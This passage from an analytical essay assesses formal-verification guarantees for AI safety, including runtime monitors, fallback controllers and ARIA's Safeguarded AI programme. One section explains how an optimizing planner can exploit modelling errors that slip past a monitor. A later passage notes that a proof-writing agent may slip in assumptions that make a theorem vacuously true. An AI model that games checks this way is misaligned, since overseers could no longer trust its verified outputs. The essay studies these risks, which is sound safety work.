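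Ammann also argues that a conservative model doesn't need complete data about initial conditions. This is true of the car, where being unsure of its position by half a metre adds half a metre to the room it needs. The argument is less helpful where small differences grow quickly, as in an epidemic, because the range of possible outcomes soon becomes too wide to rule out harm.

The third defence is that a guarantee need not promise zero failures. A proof can establish, for example, that a part has at most a 1% chance of overheating. Stochastic dL supports statements of this kind, but their reliability depends on the probabilities people put into the model. A distribution over several world models must also include the true one, as must Fulton and Platzer's set of candidate models.

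Runtime checks are the defence closest to established dL practice. Ammann proposes a monitor that compares observations with the model and switches to a more conservative controller if they disagree. In ModelPlex, the monitor tests a premise of the guarantee, so the theorem would be weaker without it. Another commenter misunderstands this role when calling monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee".

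Ammann proposes a design to answer some critics' objection that guarantees will cover only short periods. It lets an advanced, unverified controller act as long as a simple baseline controller could still bring the system to safety afterwards. The braking car's test works in much the same way, and its guarantee covers a drive of any length.

This answer is convincing for machines that can stop safely. Switching off an AI system that writes software or advises people does not recall the programs and messages it has already sent. As with an aircraft that cannot stop in mid-air, the designers would have to find a fallback that is safe from every permitted state.

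### Searching for the model's errors

Engineers can often tolerate rare modelling errors because normal use doesn't involve searching for them. An AI system's search for high-scoring plans may lead it to those errors, even if it doesn't intend harm.

Suppose an automated delivery car chooses among 100 routes, and low sun makes its perception software overestimate distances on 1% of routes. On those routes, the controller monitor allows the car to accelerate when it should brake, so they appear faster in the records. A driver who picks a route at random encounters the fault 1% of the time. A planner that always picks the fastest route encounters it whenever at least one of the 100 routes has the fault. If the faults are independent, the probability is

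```
1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%
```

A larger search can exploit rarer errors. With a million candidate plans and an error in one plan in a million, the chance that the search has at least one error to exploit is again about 63%.

This undermines the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ if engineers estimate ε from normal use, because a better optimizer can make the same error more frequent. The bounds from recorded runs have the same weakness, since they assume that future runs resemble the recorded ones. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem when they warn that powerful AI will probably create unprecedented situations. A search can reveal many failures, as in the highway network, where thousands came to light only when the verifier searched for them.

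Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if no proof of safety exists, malicious AGIs will very likely find and exploit the vulnerabilities. But an AGI that can find an unproved weakness in a program can also look for a false assumption in a world model. Their argument therefore supports proofs over tests only where the assumptions can withstand such a search.

A dL proof provides some protection here because it covers every combination of decisions and disturbances within the model's bounds, so searching among them cannot produce a violation. The danger comes from errors outside those bounds. It is therefore better to rely on bounds that cleverness cannot change, such as a pedestrian's top speed, than on estimates of how often something goes wrong.

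Designers can also limit what the optimizer can exploit. Feng and colleagues do this by having their learning program assign weights to measurements it has no access to.

Dalrymple and colleagues add that a system should be able to satisfy its safety specification completely, so that there is less pressure to optimise it further. The condition x ≤ m has this property, because a car that satisfies it has nothing more to gain from it. However, any separate reward for speed still pushes the car towards the limit of what its test permits, where it has no margin for a modelling error.

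### What cheaper proofs change

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that dozens of AI agents working under one researcher took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic had published in September. Kabra and colleagues had already used GPT-5 to find dL proofs that previously required an expert. Writing proofs is therefore becoming a much smaller obstacle than it was when most of the dL case studies appeared.

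Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. The statement is short, and mathematicians agree on what it means. Once a reliable checker accepts the proof, the theorem is established. An accepted proof about the braking car still leaves open whether the brakes can slow it at 5 m/s², because no step of the proof involves measuring them.

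Making proofs easier to produce can still narrow the gap indirectly. Strauss and Mitsch left tyre friction out of their model because it would have made the proof harder, and engineers with AI provers may no longer need to leave such details out. They can also redo the proof whenever they revise the model and try many planted faults, each of which needs its own proof attempt.

There is also a new risk that an agent asked to produce an accepted proof may add an assumption that makes the theorem vacuously true, and it can do this far faster than people can read the results. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, Ammann (2026) expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and surrounding assumptions as AI takes over the proving. The programme therefore also funds tools to help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

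It is less clear whether AI can help as much with modelling. Dickson expected AI to improve theorem proving but to help little with models before superintelligence. One reason was that human-level AI would only add more expert labour to fields that had already absorbed millions of hours of it. The speed of the Fermat proof weakens that reason as it applies to formal work, but the project did not model a physical system.

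There is less published evidence on modelling. Dalrymple and colleagues cite work in which language models write probabilistic programs to serve as world models, but they name predictive accuracy as one of the main difficulties. Ammann's 2025 reply gives the example of Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned in a simulation fitted to data. The developers modelled the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. No one has proved a bound on that approximation's error, so the robot is evidence that a fitted model can be useful, but not that it is a safe over-approximation.

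AI may also help by proposing alternative models and choosing experiments that distinguish between them. But writing the equations faster doesn't reduce the time it takes to perform the thousands of emergency stops needed to support a value of B. And if the same AI system plans the actions and writes the world model, both may contain the same mistake, which a proof would not detect.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

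The largest test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run since mid-2024. David Dalrymple led the programme first, and Ammann now directs it. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI can be economically useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies its outputs before they take effect.

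ARIA had planned to fund a team to develop the machine-learning capabilities the programme needed, but cancelled that phase in late 2025. The programme's leaders explained in an interview (ARIA, 2025) that they now expected many of these capabilities to arrive soon without special funding. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for the work to tools for modelling and verification. In a plan dated May 2026, Ammann also considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, beginning with secure software.

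ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces £22 million for eight new projects, which will test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. ARIA accepts further applications in quarterly batches, though it expects to fund only a few. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

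Starting with software makes sense given the experience with dL, because a formal model can match software more closely than it can match a physical system. Ammann's plan cites HACMS, an earlier US military research programme whose verified components, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. This is strong evidence for verified software on a physical machine, but the proofs covered the software and did not establish that the helicopter would fly safely.

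The plan is to move later to physical systems in areas such as energy, transport and medical devices. One proposed design combines a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, much as VeriPhy does. According to the plan, verification of scientific models with uncertain causes, such as those of epidemics and climate, may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. This is close to the change of name Smith proposed in 1985.

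The May 2026 plan reports no completed demonstration of a guaranteed-safe AI system on a physical machine. The recent studies of the highway network and Autoware do not provide one, because both relied on simulators. The 2026 brake tests by Lützow, Urbano and colleagues used real hardware but no AI controller.
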